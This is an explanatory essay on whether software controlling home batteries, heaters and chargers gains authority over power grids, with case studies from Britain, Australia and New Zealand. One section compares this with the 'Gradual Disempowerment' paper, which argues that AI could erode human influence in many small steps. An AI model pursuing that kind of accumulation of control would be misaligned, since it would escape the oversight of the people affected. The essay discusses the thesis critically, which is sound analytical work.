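# Does control of the power grid pass to home batteries, thermostats and chargers without anyone approving it?

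## How a power grid is balanced and what devices in homes now decide

Software now decides when millions of home batteries, thermostats, heat pumps and car chargers use, store or release electricity. Together, these devices can shift as much power as large power stations produce. Does this amount to control of the grid that no regulator approved, or do market rules, device limits and the ability to override the devices keep their combined effect within bounds?

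Each decision a home device makes is small. A home battery, for example, charges from rooftop solar panels around midday. At six in the evening, its software starts running the house on the stored energy, so the house draws less power from the grid. This happens without anyone pressing a button or consulting the system operator, the body legally responsible for balancing supply and demand across the grid.

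### Why supply and demand must match

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so generators and batteries have to supply electricity in the same second that customers use it. The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Mains electricity is alternating current, which means its voltage swings from positive to negative and back, in Britain 50 times a second (50 hertz, or Hz). *What is frequency?*, a guide from Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), explains that frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand.

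In conventional power stations, heavy turbines spin in step with the grid's frequency. When customers draw more power than the generators are putting in, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning turbines, so they slow and the frequency falls. The supplier EDF explains that after one large generator fails, the weight of turbines elsewhere keeps them at speed for a few seconds before they slow, which softens the fall. Wind and solar generation lack this effect, called inertia, as Homan and Brown (2020) note in a study of five years of British frequency readings. As wind and solar replace conventional turbines, the same failure therefore changes the frequency faster.

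The whole grid has a single frequency. An engineer watching it can tell that supply and demand no longer match, and roughly by how much, but not whether a power station has failed or half a million car chargers have started at once.

### Response, reserve, dispatch and disconnection

NESO's licence requires it to keep the frequency within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz, and its control room aims to stay within 0.2 Hz. Several layers of action keep it there, and they are easiest to follow through a single event, such as the sudden failure of a large power station on a winter afternoon.

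Batteries and generators under contract respond first, measuring the frequency locally and changing their output without waiting for an instruction. *Frequency Response Services*, a page from NESO's predecessor, National Grid ESO, distinguishes dynamic response, which adjusts continuously to second-by-second changes, from non-dynamic response, which usually switches on when the frequency reaches a set value. Dynamic Containment, which the operator launched in 2020, acts within half a second.

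Response slows and then stops the fall, but reserve has to replace the missing power. Reserve is spare capacity that the operator keeps ready and consumers ultimately pay for. A national security standard sets the amount, which currently equals the largest single infeed to the system at any time, according to NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?*. This measure makes sense where large failures come from large machines, but it does not count the combined size of a fleet of home batteries, because the fleet has no single connection to the grid.

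Dispatch is the everyday layer, in which the system operator instructs power stations, batteries and large loads how much to produce or consume. Britain's main tool for this is the Balancing Mechanism, a market that runs close to real time. Every half hour, participants submit the prices at which they would raise or lower their output. The control room compares these with its forecast of demand and instructs the cheapest suitable participants for the next 30 minutes.

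If all of this fails, relays in substations disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the system. In Britain, they disconnect the first block when the grid's frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, and further blocks at lower frequencies until the fall stops. On 9 August 2019, disconnecting the first block cut off more than a million customers.

### Where the system operator's authority comes from

In Britain, too, the authority comes from several layers of rules. Statute, most recently the Energy Act 2023, provides for NESO's role, and a licence from Ofgem, the energy regulator, sets its duties. The security standard fixes the backup NESO must hold, and the Grid Code, a technical rule book, sets out how it deals with generators and other users of the national network.

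The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) used such powers in 2022, when extreme prices coincided with a cold snap and failures at power stations. It issued around 500 directions covering more than 5 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity and then suspended the entire eastern electricity market, according to a speech by its chief executive (AEMO, 2026).

Automation has worked inside this structure for decades. In North America and continental Europe, automatic generation control adjusts the output of participating power stations every few seconds to correct small imbalances. In an emergency, load-shedding relays disconnect customers faster than any engineer could. No person approves each action, but engineers and regulators approved both mechanisms beforehand, for a stated task and at a stated scale. They specified which plants could be adjusted and within what range, and which blocks of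 customers would be disconnected at what grid frequency. It is unclear whether anyone ever approved a task and a scale for all home devices together.

The operator also has less information about the parts of the network closer to customers. NESO's control room can see generators on the national network but not "embedded" generation, which connects to local networks. Its forecasters estimate embedded generation from the weather, demand curves from earlier years and guesses about behaviour, such as how many people will switch on a television for a football final.

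### Four ways of deciding for a device

Engineers call the part of the system at or near customers' premises the grid edge. A device there can receive its instructions in four ways, which differ in who decides what the device does and who can see that decision.

**Some devices follow a fixed local rule.** The battery in the opening example stores surplus solar power for use in the evening. The manufacturer or installer usually sets this rule, and the householder can change it. On 27 January 2026, with temperatures above 43°C, demand in the Australian state of Victoria broke a 17-year-old record by nearly 200 megawatts (MW). AEMO found that homes with batteries were each drawing 1.4 kilowatts (80%) less from the grid at that moment than homes with solar panels alone. Most of these batteries were in what AEMO calls passive mode, storing the home's own solar power, and some also charged during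 hours when the retailer offered free electricity. The household can watch this happen on an app, and the manufacturer often can too, but the grid operator sees only that demand is lower than it would otherwise have been.

**A device can respond to a tariff on its own.** Its software reads prices and works out the cheapest hours. Costo describes a battery that charges when wholesale prices are low and discharges when they spike in the afternoon, either to supply the household or to sell power back to the grid. The retailer sets the prices, the household picks the tariff, and the software schedules the battery. The retailer learns the result from the meter, while the operator has to forecast it.

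Tariffs of this kind are likely to spread in Britain. More than 11.3 million smart meters had moved to half-hourly settlement by mid-June 2026, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026). Under that system, a supplier bears the cost of what its customers use in each half hour, so it has a reason to steer their use towards the cheaper half hours.

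A driver tells an app that the car must be full by seven in the morning, and the energy supplier's servers choose the hours of charging within that limit. The British government calls this load control. *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (DESNZ, 2026) describes it as organisations adjusting the electricity use of appliances in response to system or price signals, with the consumer's consent and within the consumer's preferences. Only the company can see its whole fleet, because each driver sees one car and the system operator sees neither the fleet nor the schedule unless the company reports them. Britain plans to require a licence for such companies from March 2028.

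**Dispatch within a virtual power plant.** An aggregator is a company that controls many small devices together and sells or uses their combined flexibility. A virtual power plant (VPP) is a group of these devices run as if they were one power station. *Aggregated Distributed Energy Resources in 2024*, a guide for American state regulators, describes how a VPP is dispatched (Bieler, Goldenberg et al., 2024). Dispatch may start when demand passes a threshold, or when devices that the aggregator has bid into a wholesale market turn out cheaper than the alternatives. The utility or aggregator running the programme receives a signal, and its software passes it on to the devices. Participants typically get a notice and can often opt out. Battery owners can also usually keep part of the charge for themselves (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025).

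In a VPP, the operator or utility decides how much power it wants and when. The aggregator, which sees each device, decides which homes provide it, while the operator sees only the total. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which the operator's own instruction can reach into the home, though indirectly. How closely a regulator watches a VPP depends on who runs it. If an investor-owned utility runs the programme itself, the utility's regulator oversees it. If a third party sells services to the utility under contract, Bieler and colleagues record a frequent criticism that the VPP probably faces limited regulatory oversight or none.

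Devices on a cloud schedule or in a VPP are *orchestrated*, meaning they follow a central scheduler. Devices on a local rule or a tariff are *passive*, meaning they follow their own settings or the household's prices. A new contract or a change of settings can move the same battery from one group to the other overnight. Passive devices can still help the grid, as the evening in Victoria showed. AEMO's complaint is that devices that are invisible both in real time and ahead of dispatch keep the market from accurately anticipating the balance of supply and demand. It wants enough data to forecast well, but thinks collecting data from every device would be overwhelming and unnecessary.

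### How much power is at stake

Australia has the clearest count of home batteries. AEMO reported in June 2026 that around 600,000 homes had one, nearly three times California's figure, and that households had installed more than 400,000 batteries in the previous twelve months. If every one of those homes cut its draw by the 1.4 kilowatts seen in Victoria, the total reduction would be 840 MW, about the output of a large generating unit. This is only a rough guide, because the Victorian figure comes from one extremely hot evening.

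Britain measures a broader category called consumer-led flexibility, which is the voluntary shifting of electricity use by households, businesses and public institutions, with or without automation. The government's Clean Power 2030 Action Plan aims to raise it from 2.5 GW in 2023 to 10–12 GW by 2030. The UK government's *Clean flexibility roadmap* (2025) gives a lower figure of 1.6 GW for 2024, which comes from NESO's scenario modelling and probably reflects a different way of counting rather than a fall.

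The same modelling shows where the growth would come from:

| Source of flexibility in Britain (GW) | 2024 | 2030 scenario | 2050 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and commercial users | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Appliances in homes | 0.3 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Electric cars that shift their charging hours | 0.2 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| Cars feeding power back to the grid | 0.0 | 1.2 | 40.6 |
| All consumer-led flexibility, including heat storage and district heating | 1.6 | 10.3 | 74.6 |

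In 2024, industry and commerce supplied half of the total. By 2030, in this scenario, home appliances and cars would supply two thirds.

Little of this flexibility needs to go through the control room. The 10–12 GW includes both explicit flexibility, which someone sells as a service, and implicit flexibility, which follows prices (NESO, 2026). In its *Electricity Markets Roadmap*, NESO expects most of it to come from the wholesale market. If that is right, most of Britain's new flexibility will respond to trades and tariffs, and the operator will mostly be forecasting it.

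For the United States, the nearest equivalent is the capacity of virtual power plants (VPPs). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated 37.5 GW across roughly 2,000 VPPs in North America in 2025, and Heatmap News' *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026) still gave that as the latest estimate in October 2026. For the United States alone, S&P Global (2025) cites a Department of Energy figure of about 30 GW. Both figures mostly count capacity outside homes. Residential customers provided 10.2% of the VPP capacity in wholesale markets in 2025, up from 8.8% a year earlier, according to the American Public Power Association's report on the same Wood Mackenzie study. VPP totals also leave out passive devices, which made up most of the batteries operating in Victoria.

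In June 2026, Tesla, the solar installer Sunrun and the energy platform Renew Home announced the largest American plan based on home devices. They agreed to deliver more than 16 GW to utilities and data-centre companies, using over 8 million thermostats and other devices and "hundreds of thousands" of home batteries, according to Bonner (2026), in *Tesla, Sunrun, Renew Home announce 16GW VPP framework, focus on PJM*. These are the companies' own figures for what the devices could offer. In Virginia, which has one of the densest clusters of data centres, the companies reported a little over 300 MW ready for immediate use. Tesla and Sunrun's home batteries had already delivered 535 MW to California in 2025, according to Costo.

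## The case that control builds up without anyone granting it

One view is that control over the combined power of home devices builds up without anyone granting it. Others hold that market rules and device limits contain that control, or that regulators grant it knowingly, a piece at a time. The case for the first view starts with the approval that a large power station needs. Its owner has to satisfy a regulator and the system operator before the plant sends out any power. Australian households have installed batteries that together can shift as much power as a large power station, and nobody had to approve the total.

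Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Regulators approve each device, or exempt it from approval, at its own size.
2. Devices share tariffs, weather and software, so many of them act in the same direction at the same time and their actions add up.
3. The system operator has to plan around the sum.
4. No approval ever addressed the sum.
5. Automated decisions carry authority over the grid if they take effect without a person's approval and others have to plan around them.

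It follows that device software, together with the companies that set its rules, holds authority over the grid that nobody granted.

### Which premises are matters of fact

When regulators approve a home battery, they check the unit and the wires on its street, but not how many similar batteries the country has. Those batteries can still act together. If a retailer offers free electricity from eleven in the morning, every battery on that tariff has a reason to start charging at eleven. Batteries on other tariffs may not, so the total increase in demand depends on how many batteries are on each tariff.

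AEMO's complaint about devices it cannot observe shows that the Australian operator already has to plan around their combined effect. Energy Catalyst's *Transmission-Distribution Coordination (TDC)* (2025), a consultancy report for Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, explains that if forecasts neglect how much home devices vary, the operator needs extra reserve to cover the errors. Britain's reserve standard uses a single-infeed measure and does not yet count fleets of home devices.

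Whether any approval covered the total depends on what counts as approval. The British government has a 2030 target for consumer-led flexibility, so it has at least considered the total. But the target does not specify who may control that power or how quickly they may change it, so it is not an explicit grant, meaning a licence, rule or order by which a regulator knowingly permits a party to control a stated amount or kind of power. Someone who requires an explicit grant will therefore accept the premise that no approval covered the total, but someone who thinks public policy can confer authority will not.

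Checking devices one by one would not fill the gap, because a battery that passes every laboratory test can still belong to a fleet that starts too fast. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources makes a similar point about AI agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, saying that nobody can find a group's joint failures by examining each agent separately.

The last premise defines what some writers call algorithmic authority, and most of the disagreement is about this definition. The obvious objection is that system operators also plan around cold fronts and football finals, which have no authority over the grid. A defender can reply that a company can move its whole fleet's charging hours by editing a schedule, whereas no company decides when a cold front arrives. That reply works well for orchestrated devices but less well for the passive batteries that cut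 demand in Victoria in January 2026. No one chose the total reduction there, although a retailer's tariff or a manufacturer's remote access could change it.

### Rules that apply to one plant at a time

The institutional version of the argument concerns size thresholds. Grid rules treat small plants lightly because one acting alone can do little harm, and supervising it would cost more than it was worth. This reasoning holds as long as small plants act independently. But if 100,000 home batteries, each able to draw or supply 5 kilowatts, all switch from charging to discharging, they shift the grid's balance by 1,000 MW. A single plant that could do that would normally have to give the operator its schedule and follow dispatch. A threshold set in megawatts per plant never applies to the batteries, however many there are, because each one stays below it.

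A recent Dutch proposal shows how such a rule works. TenneT, the Dutch system operator, publishes figures on the balance between supply and demand, and companies adjust their output in response. *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen* (2025) would limit how fast they do so. Generating units of types C and D, the two largest classes in the European rules, must already be able to keep their rate of change between 1% and 20% a minute, but they are not required to do so, as they would be under the new article. A fleet of home batteries reacting to the same figures could switch between charging and discharging within seconds, but each battery would be far too small to count as type C.

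Thresholds do not exempt everyone. A company that sells a fleet's output in a wholesale market usually has to register there, though how many companies this covers varies by country. The gap is widest for companies that influence devices without selling anything to the operator. Energy Catalyst is referring to these companies when it warns that aggregators, car manufacturers and other newcomers will gain influence over the system "without any obligation or accountability for system security" unless someone coordinates them. Energy Catalyst's *Systemic Issues & Transformation Risks* (2025), a companion report, lists large third parties alongside AEMO and the network companies as bodies that can affect the grid's stability. AEMO and the network companies have legal duties that match this influence, but a car manufacturer's duties mostly concern its cars.

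### Hidden coupling: controllers that cannot observe one another

Engineers reached a similar worry through grid architecture, the study of a power system's overall structure, including who measures what, who decides and who instructs whom. Its best-known advocate is Jeffrey Taft, former chief architect for electric grid transformation at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab. His *Selected Grid Architecture Principles and Consequences* (2019) names several faults that a coordination structure must avoid, two of which matter most here.

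Hidden coupling occurs when separate controllers act on the same system while each observes only part of it. Suppose strong midday sun has pushed the voltage in a street 4 volts too high. An aggregator's software measures this and makes its customers' batteries charge just enough to bring the voltage down by 4 volts. This works if it acts alone, but if a second aggregator's software does the same thing in the same street at the same moment, the voltage falls by 8 volts and ends up 4 volts too low. Both programs then measure the new error and correct in the other direction, and the voltage goes back to 4 volts too high.

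If the error is *e* and *n* controllers each correct all of it at once, the next error is (1 − *n*) × *e*. One controller removes the error. With two, the error stays the same size but changes sign at every step, and with three it also doubles each time. Each program would pass any test that its maker ran on it alone, because the fault appears only when enough customers in one street have signed up with different companies. Real controllers usually correct only part of the error at each step, so it would take more than two of them to cause the problem.

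Power systems have always contained many control loops, which mostly avoid interfering with each other because engineers designed them to work at different speeds. In the United States, the loop that trims the frequency updates every four or six seconds, while the dispatch of power stations typically runs on cycles of five and fifteen minutes, so the faster loop settles before the slower one acts. Aggregators have no agreement to separate the speeds of their control loops, either with each other or with the local network company, which uses its own equipment to regulate voltage.

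### Tier bypassing: instructions that skip the local network

A grid has tiers, with the national network at the top, then the local networks, then the homes. Tier bypassing occurs when a party at one tier instructs devices more than one tier away, which in practice means an outside party directs home batteries without going through the company that runs the local wires.

Suppose the system operator needs more power on a winter evening and instructs an aggregator to supply 1 megawatt. The aggregator's software picks the 200 fullest batteries, which supply 5 kilowatts each. Ten of them share a street transformer rated at 25 kilowatts. If those homes are using little power, the batteries push close to 50 kilowatts back through it. The local network company knows the transformer's rating but was not told about the instruction, and the aggregator does not know the rating. A fuse blows, ten homes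 lose their supply, and the system operator loses part of the power it asked for.

The conflict can also start with local network companies. Energy Catalyst describes them switching off groups of home devices because of conditions on their own wires, which removes capacity the system operator had counted on in its forecast. In another of its examples, home devices push the voltage on a local line outside its limits by helping to steady the national frequency.

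An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2016) found a precedent in California's early wholesale market. The market's rules divided the state into zones and left out the limits of the wires inside each zone. Traders made deals that the network could not carry, and the grid operator had to undo them in real time. The article's remedy for home devices is to make the local network company responsible for everything below each connection to the national network. The company would combine all local devices, including those of aggregators, into a single bid, and decide for itself how to carry out any instruction it received in return.

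Taft's scheme also includes gapping, where no higher tier controls a device. A battery that follows its own settings is a clear case. A regulator who stopped tier bypassing by forbidding outside instructions might turn orchestrated batteries into gapped ones.

### Warnings since 2012

The engineering argument predates most home batteries and began with Cisco, which stood to sell more network equipment if utilities accepted it. In *Ultra Large-Scale Power System Control Architecture*, written for Cisco's energy networks unit, Taft and De Martini (2012) wrote that the stability of the grid "could collapse" under new dynamics and a complexity too great for traditional analysis.

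In 2014 Taft and De Martini, with Geiger, developed the warning into a longer report. They argued that utilities were adding controls for new devices ad hoc, one programme at a time, and that the resulting problems would appear only once a large share of customers had such devices. They also warned that loads programmed to respond to prices could cause "flash crashes" in power markets. The term comes from finance, where automated traders reacting to one another can drive a price down and back up within minutes. On a grid, a low price could switch on many loads at once. Their demand would push the price up, which would switch them off again, and power stations would have to follow each swing.

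Taft (2015) states the claim more flatly in *Grid Architecture as a Means to Understand the Interactions of Power Systems*, a set of slides that the US federal energy regulator has published. Taft writes that tier bypassing "leads to destabilization" but includes no measurements to support this.

Two later essays are more specific about when the trouble should appear. Taft, in *Grid Structure Loops*, argues that aggregators whose territories overlap end up interacting through the wires they share, whether or not they know it. Asking customers a day ahead to use less power may never cause a problem, but running decision cycles of fifteen minutes or less can. Delay makes this worse, because an instruction that passes through several companies may arrive after the condition that prompted it has gone. Taft reports that prices oscillated in field trials where devices traded automatically, and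 that limits on solar exports oscillated in schemes where the network company adjusts them continually. Taft doesn't identify the trials or the schemes, so readers can't check how large the swings were or whether anyone fixed them.

Taft also concedes in the essay that residential aggregators have nearly disappeared from American wholesale markets because their business models were unprofitable, and that some utilities control home devices directly, which makes interactions easier to manage. The first point is hard to reconcile with the Wood Mackenzie figures, which show the residential share of capacity in those markets rising. Even by those figures, overlapping residential fleets are still a small part of the American market.

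Taft, in *DER Control Requires Co-Control*, looks at the same problem from the control room. If one system dispatches power stations while another cuts solar output and household demand without coordinating with it, the first treats the second's actions as a disturbance and works to cancel them. Taft proposes that the two systems negotiate continually. Both Taft and AEMO object that sending readings from every device to the control room would overwhelm it. Taft presents the uncoordinated arrangement as a mistake to avoid and hopes that nobody actually uses it.

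European operators have begun to treat collective reactions to published signals as a practical concern. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) considers whether Sweden should publish balancing prices close to real time. It predicts more flexibility and lower costs, but lists overreaction among the risks. *Codewijzigingsvoorstel biedprijsladder*, a proposal by the Dutch joint system operators, would change when TenneT first publishes the bids for each quarter hour. The operators note that algorithmic trading is growing steadily while the balancing market becomes more volatile. The two trends may have separate causes. These cases come closest to the flash-crash warning, but they concern companies that trade in the balancing market, and the Dutch limit on rates of change applies to large generating units.

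### How far the argument resembles gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work in many small steps, without any sudden takeover or coordinated bid for power. The paper predicts that competition will disadvantage firms that insist on close human oversight. Half-hourly settlement gives British electricity suppliers a comparable reason to schedule customers' car charging automatically rather than send reminders. The paper also predicts that regulation will lag behind deployment, as size thresholds arguably do on the grid.

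The central argument of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't apply to households and the grid. They hold that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on human labour, and that people lose this leverage once machines do the work. Households never had that kind of leverage over the grid. They own the battery and can choose their supplier, and automation changes neither.

Their argument also depends on the loss of control being effectively irreversible, with economic power bringing political influence that then protects it. A household can take its battery out of a fleet by changing a contract. But a system operator that has planned for 10 GW of flexible demand instead of new power stations cannot do without the fleets at short notice. This is ordinary dependence, though, and building new power stations would end it.

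In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for counting only the feedback that reinforces a loss of control and leaving out resistance and correction. The criticism applies equally to the claim about the grid. Dutch operators proposed a limit after noticing fast reactions to a published signal, and Britain plans to license load control. Anyone who argues that control only accumulates has to explain why corrections like these will come too late or miss their target.

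### A warning is not evidence that control has passed

In 2014, Taft, De Martini and Geiger described what could follow if devices multiplied under ad hoc controls. The first objection to the whole case is that their warning does not show that anything has happened since. Their defenders can fairly answer that problems that appear only at high penetration cannot be seen before then. But they could give the same answer after any number of uneventful years, so the claim needs evidence from a place where penetration is already high.

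Australia is the closest example, but the batteries in Victoria eased the strain on the grid in January 2026, and AEMO's complaint was about forecasting. One evening cannot settle the question, especially since the overlapping, fast-acting fleets that worry Taft were a minority there.

Better evidence of oscillation would still not show that control passes to anyone. When hidden coupling makes two aggregators push a street's voltage up and down between them, the local network company loses control of the voltage, but neither aggregator gains it. To show a transfer of control, supporters of the claim need a case in which a company moved a fleet of devices at its own discretion, in a way no regulator had permitted, and the system operator had to adjust.

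## The case that home devices stay within bounds

Market operators, aggregators, advocates of virtual power plants and some regulators hold versions of the view that home devices' control over the grid stays bounded. They accept that system operators have to plan around the devices' combined effect, but deny that this effect can grow or move without limit.

Three sources, from America, Britain and Australia, want rules for home devices but expect fairly ordinary ones to be enough. Bieler and colleagues told American state regulators that unmanaged devices could disrupt the grid and make utilities build more of it, but that groups of devices, properly managed and paid, could cut costs. They expect aggregators to prevent the disorder that Taft expects them to cause. In its *Response to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero’s consultation*, the British innovation centre Energy Systems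 Catapult welcomes a licence for companies that control household demand, because clear legal duties would make them more accountable. But it wants the duties to match the risk, and it fears that high fixed costs would shut out small software firms. In Australia, AEMO's chief executive urged the industry in June 2026 not to hold up progress while it looked for a perfect solution.

### Four limits that are meant to work together

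The argument rests on four limits. Market rules set what an aggregator may sell and penalize it if it fails to deliver. Each device can draw or supply power only as fast as its hardware allows. Households and operators can override the software. Households also have different needs, so their devices rarely all do the same thing at once.

Suppose an aggregator controls 40,000 home batteries, each able to supply 5 kilowatts, and wants to sell power to the system operator for two hours on a winter evening. Together the batteries can't supply more than 200 MW, whatever the software does. The company will sell less than that, perhaps 100 MW, because some batteries will be half empty, some families will be using theirs to cook, and some owners will have kept back charge in case of a power cut. The company loses money if it delivers only 60 MW, and owners who wanted their batteries full can opt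 out or change supplier if it drains them.

Each limit addresses a problem that another misses. A penalty comes after the event, so it can't stop a faulty instruction, but the hardware ceiling keeps the fault below 200 MW. The threat of a penalty discourages a company from discharging its fleet at the wrong hour, which the ceiling doesn't prevent.

The hardware limit weakens as fleets grow, because nobody caps the number of batteries. AEMO's *2026 Integrated System Plan* (2026), a plan for the eastern Australian grid, forecasts 35 gigawatts of small batteries there by 2050 in its most likely scenario, compared with peak demand of about 33 gigawatts today. Stored energy would limit the batteries more, because they would hold 78 gigawatt-hours, enough for a little over two hours at full output.

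The argument also depends on the four limits failing independently. One bad software update could breach two of them at once by ignoring the owners' reserve settings and starting every battery in the same second.

Electric water heaters add much less to peak demand than they would if they all heated at once, because most tanks are already hot at any given moment. An element typically draws two or three kilowatts while it heats, but Concept Consulting's *The value of network-coordinated water heating in the Upper South Island* (2026), a report for eight New Zealand network companies, puts the contribution of water heating to national peak demand at roughly half a kilowatt per electrically heated home. Remote switching can cause heaters to run at the same time. After three hours off, many of the tanks need heat at once, so whoever turns them back on has to do it in stages.

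### Seventy years of switching water heaters

Supporters' best evidence is that utilities have switched household appliances on and off in bulk for decades. Australian network companies switch off-peak water heaters, British electricity companies used a radio signal to switch storage heaters, and American utilities turn down air conditioners on hot afternoons and give customers a bill credit in return. In New Zealand, the practice covers about half of all electricity customers.

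Leyland, in *Updating the Regulatory Settings for Distribution Networks*, traces the control of household demand in New Zealand to around 1925, when Lloyd Mandeno required homes in Tauranga to have a switch that could power the stove or the water heater but not both. This kept water heaters off while people cooked dinner. By 1959, most of the country's local power boards used ripple control, which switches water heaters off remotely. The boards paid £5 for each kilowatt of their peak demand and nothing for the energy itself, so they saved money on every kilowatt they moved out of the peak.

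A ripple system sends an audio-frequency signal through the ordinary power lines. A relay beside the customer's meter detects it and switches off the water heater, and a second signal turns the heater back on. EECA's *Ripple Control of Hot Water in New Zealand* (2020), a review by the government's energy efficiency agency, found that all 29 local network companies owned this equipment. Together, the companies could switch off about 987 MW, or 15% of national peak demand, at 1.13 million homes and businesses. Heaters generally stay off for less than three hours, and most people notice nothing because the tank keeps the water hot.

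The network companies control the switch under contracts and tariffs. At the time of the review, they could make ripple control compulsory for customers with electric water heating, though most did not. Many customers accept it in return for a discount, as Wellington Electricity's *Load control* explains to households. No regulation required the companies to maintain or use the equipment, and EECA found no industry-wide strategy for it.

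New Zealand's 987 MW therefore grew town by town, and no one explicitly approved the total. People who say that control accumulates without approval could cite it as an early example. Their opponents can reply that it served the country cheaply for seventy years, which suggests that the lack of approval matters less than how the switch works and who uses it.

The everyday faults are small. The signal travels one way, so the network company cannot tell whether a relay has responded. If a relay sticks off, somebody runs out of hot water and complains, but a relay that sticks on goes unreported because the water stays hot. Retailers sometimes wire relays wrongly when they replace meters, and the network company learns of this only if the customer reports a problem.

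### A power cut while the switch went unused

The most serious failure on record happened in New Zealand on 9 August 2021, one of the coldest nights of the year. Demand reached a new high of 7,157 MW just as the wind dropped and lake weed blocked a hydroelectric station. Transpower, the system operator, asked every local network company to cut its demand by 1%, or 71 MW in total. Some companies still had water heaters they could switch off, but others had none left and disconnected whole homes.

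More than 34,000 households in New Zealand lost power on the evening of 9 August 2021. MBIE's *Investigation into electricity supply interruptions of 9 August 2021* (2021), an inquiry for the energy minister, concluded that the power cuts were entirely avoidable. It estimated that 112 MW of ripple control, which switches off household water heaters remotely, remained unused that evening, more than the 80 MW saved by disconnecting homes.

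It blamed several things, starting with a market rule that required Transpower to treat network companies equally when it ordered cuts. Equal cuts made little sense when one company had plenty of water heating to switch off and its neighbour had none. Transpower also had no live figure for how much water heating each company could still turn off. Its staff telephoned the companies to ask, but still had only a partial view of the system. An independent report that Transpower later published described this lack of visibility as a barrier to managing such an event.

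WEL Networks, which serves Hamilton, suffered most. It had responded to early warnings by switching off all 20 MW of its water heating by six o'clock, so it could meet the request for 1% only by disconnecting homes. Transpower then sent a faulty notice that set WEL's limit too low. The company disconnected 17,751 households while water heaters elsewhere stayed on. *Authority's final review maintains Transpower's errors led to 9 August power cuts*, from the Electricity Authority, confirmed that failures of coordination and communication had led to unnecessary disconnections.

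Nobody seized control of the grid that evening, and the water heaters followed commands from their owners' network companies. That is consistent with the view that home devices stay within bounds. But supporters of that view expect market rules and operators' overrides to reinforce each other, and here a rule steered the operator away from capacity it needed. MBIE recommended that network companies switch off all their water heating before anyone disconnects a home, and that they report in real time how much they have available to switch off.

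The inquiry also found that two uses of the same heaters had competed. Network companies had already switched many of them off to relieve their own wires and reduce transmission charges, so those heaters were unavailable for the other use. A home battery that serves its owner, a local network and a national market raises the same problem.

### How far the old schemes resemble the new ones

Critics of the comparison say that control of the switch has moved from a utility that had a public duty and followed fixed rules to private companies with competing goals and changing software. New Zealand's record supports only part of this claim.

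The public duty was fairly weak. EECA noted that network companies could have earned more by abandoning ripple control, letting peaks rise and building bigger networks to meet them. Many kept using ripple control because regulators and communities expected them to, especially where the community owned the company.

The rules also changed. In June 2022, Auckland's network company, Vector, announced that it would stop routinely using hot-water control to reduce winter peaks. The regulator had changed how it shared out transmission costs, which removed the company's incentive to do so. The switching had lowered peak demand on the national network by 40 to 60 MW (Vector, 2022), about as much as a small power station provides. Vector's decision withdrew that flexibility from routine use, though the company kept the system available "for now" for grid emergencies. It broke no rule and announced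 the change publicly. The episode shows that market rules do govern what controllers do, sometimes with effects on flexibility that have little to do with a rule's main purpose.

A ripple relay can only turn a heater on and off, while a battery can also switch from charging to discharging. Changing what an older relay does generally means sending a contractor to the house, but an aggregator can change how a whole fleet of devices behaves by editing its software. With ripple control, one network company sent the signals in each area, so the hidden coupling that worries Taft had little chance to arise.

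Where several companies needed to act together, they built a shared control centre. Since 2009, eight network companies in the upper South Island have followed limits that the centre, in Christchurch, sets for each of them. Concept Consulting estimates that the arrangement lowers the region's winter peak demand by 65 to 90 MW, or 7% to 9%. It also helped Transpower put off new transmission investment, saving about NZ$11 million a year since 2021. The centre costs around NZ$200,000 a year to run. This is good evidence that separate controllers can coordinate, although these eight companies do not compete for customers.

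Retailers do compete, and they are now gaining control of water heaters. Powerco, a North Island network company, can control about 195,000 of them. After a 2024 trial with around 30,000 customers, it began opening that control to retailers, who want to avoid buying power at expensive hours, as Powerco's *Electricity demand flexibility* explains. Those hours may differ from the hours when the local wires are under strain.

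Concept Consulting proposes that network companies and retailers share the use of each heater. The network company could require access in emergencies, and would offer a discount to customers who also let it use their heaters on a set number of days a year. Retailers could use the remaining time to cut their energy costs. Concept Consulting warns that if old relays fall out of use before companies on the new platforms agree to help the networks, peak demand would rise for a few years, and network companies might build permanent capacity to meet a temporary need.

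The new platforms improve on ripple control by sending information back, so a controller can check that a device has responded. They can also let a household opt out for a weekend when guests need extra hot water. Many ripple customers could hardly have used an override, because they did not know they had the relay. In EECA's survey of 42 consumers, 23% of those who answered the question could not say whether a ripple signal controlled their water heater. Household overrides therefore explain little of why the old system worked well. It worked well mostly because it had a simple device, a hot tank and a single controller in each area, all of which a battery fleet lacks.

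### What unused flexibility costs

Tighter limits on home devices also carry risks. Households lost power in 2021 because 112 MW of demand that could have been switched off harmlessly was left on. When grid operators can't use flexible demand, they have to pay for something else. By EECA's figures, ripple control in New Zealand costs NZ$10 to NZ$27 a year for each kilowatt it can switch, compared with about NZ$130 for a kilowatt of extra capacity on the local network.

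In Australia, AEMO's draft plan of December 2025 found that the electricity system would cost A$7.2 billion less if consumers' devices responded to market signals. That figure is based on the assumption that roughly half of household and commercial batteries would do so through virtual power plants.

AEMO's final plan, published on 25 June 2026, lowers the estimated saving to A$5.2 billion by 2050. Most of the saving comes from building less grid-scale storage. The final plan still includes a figure of A$7.2 billion, but this is the saving from stronger energy efficiency.

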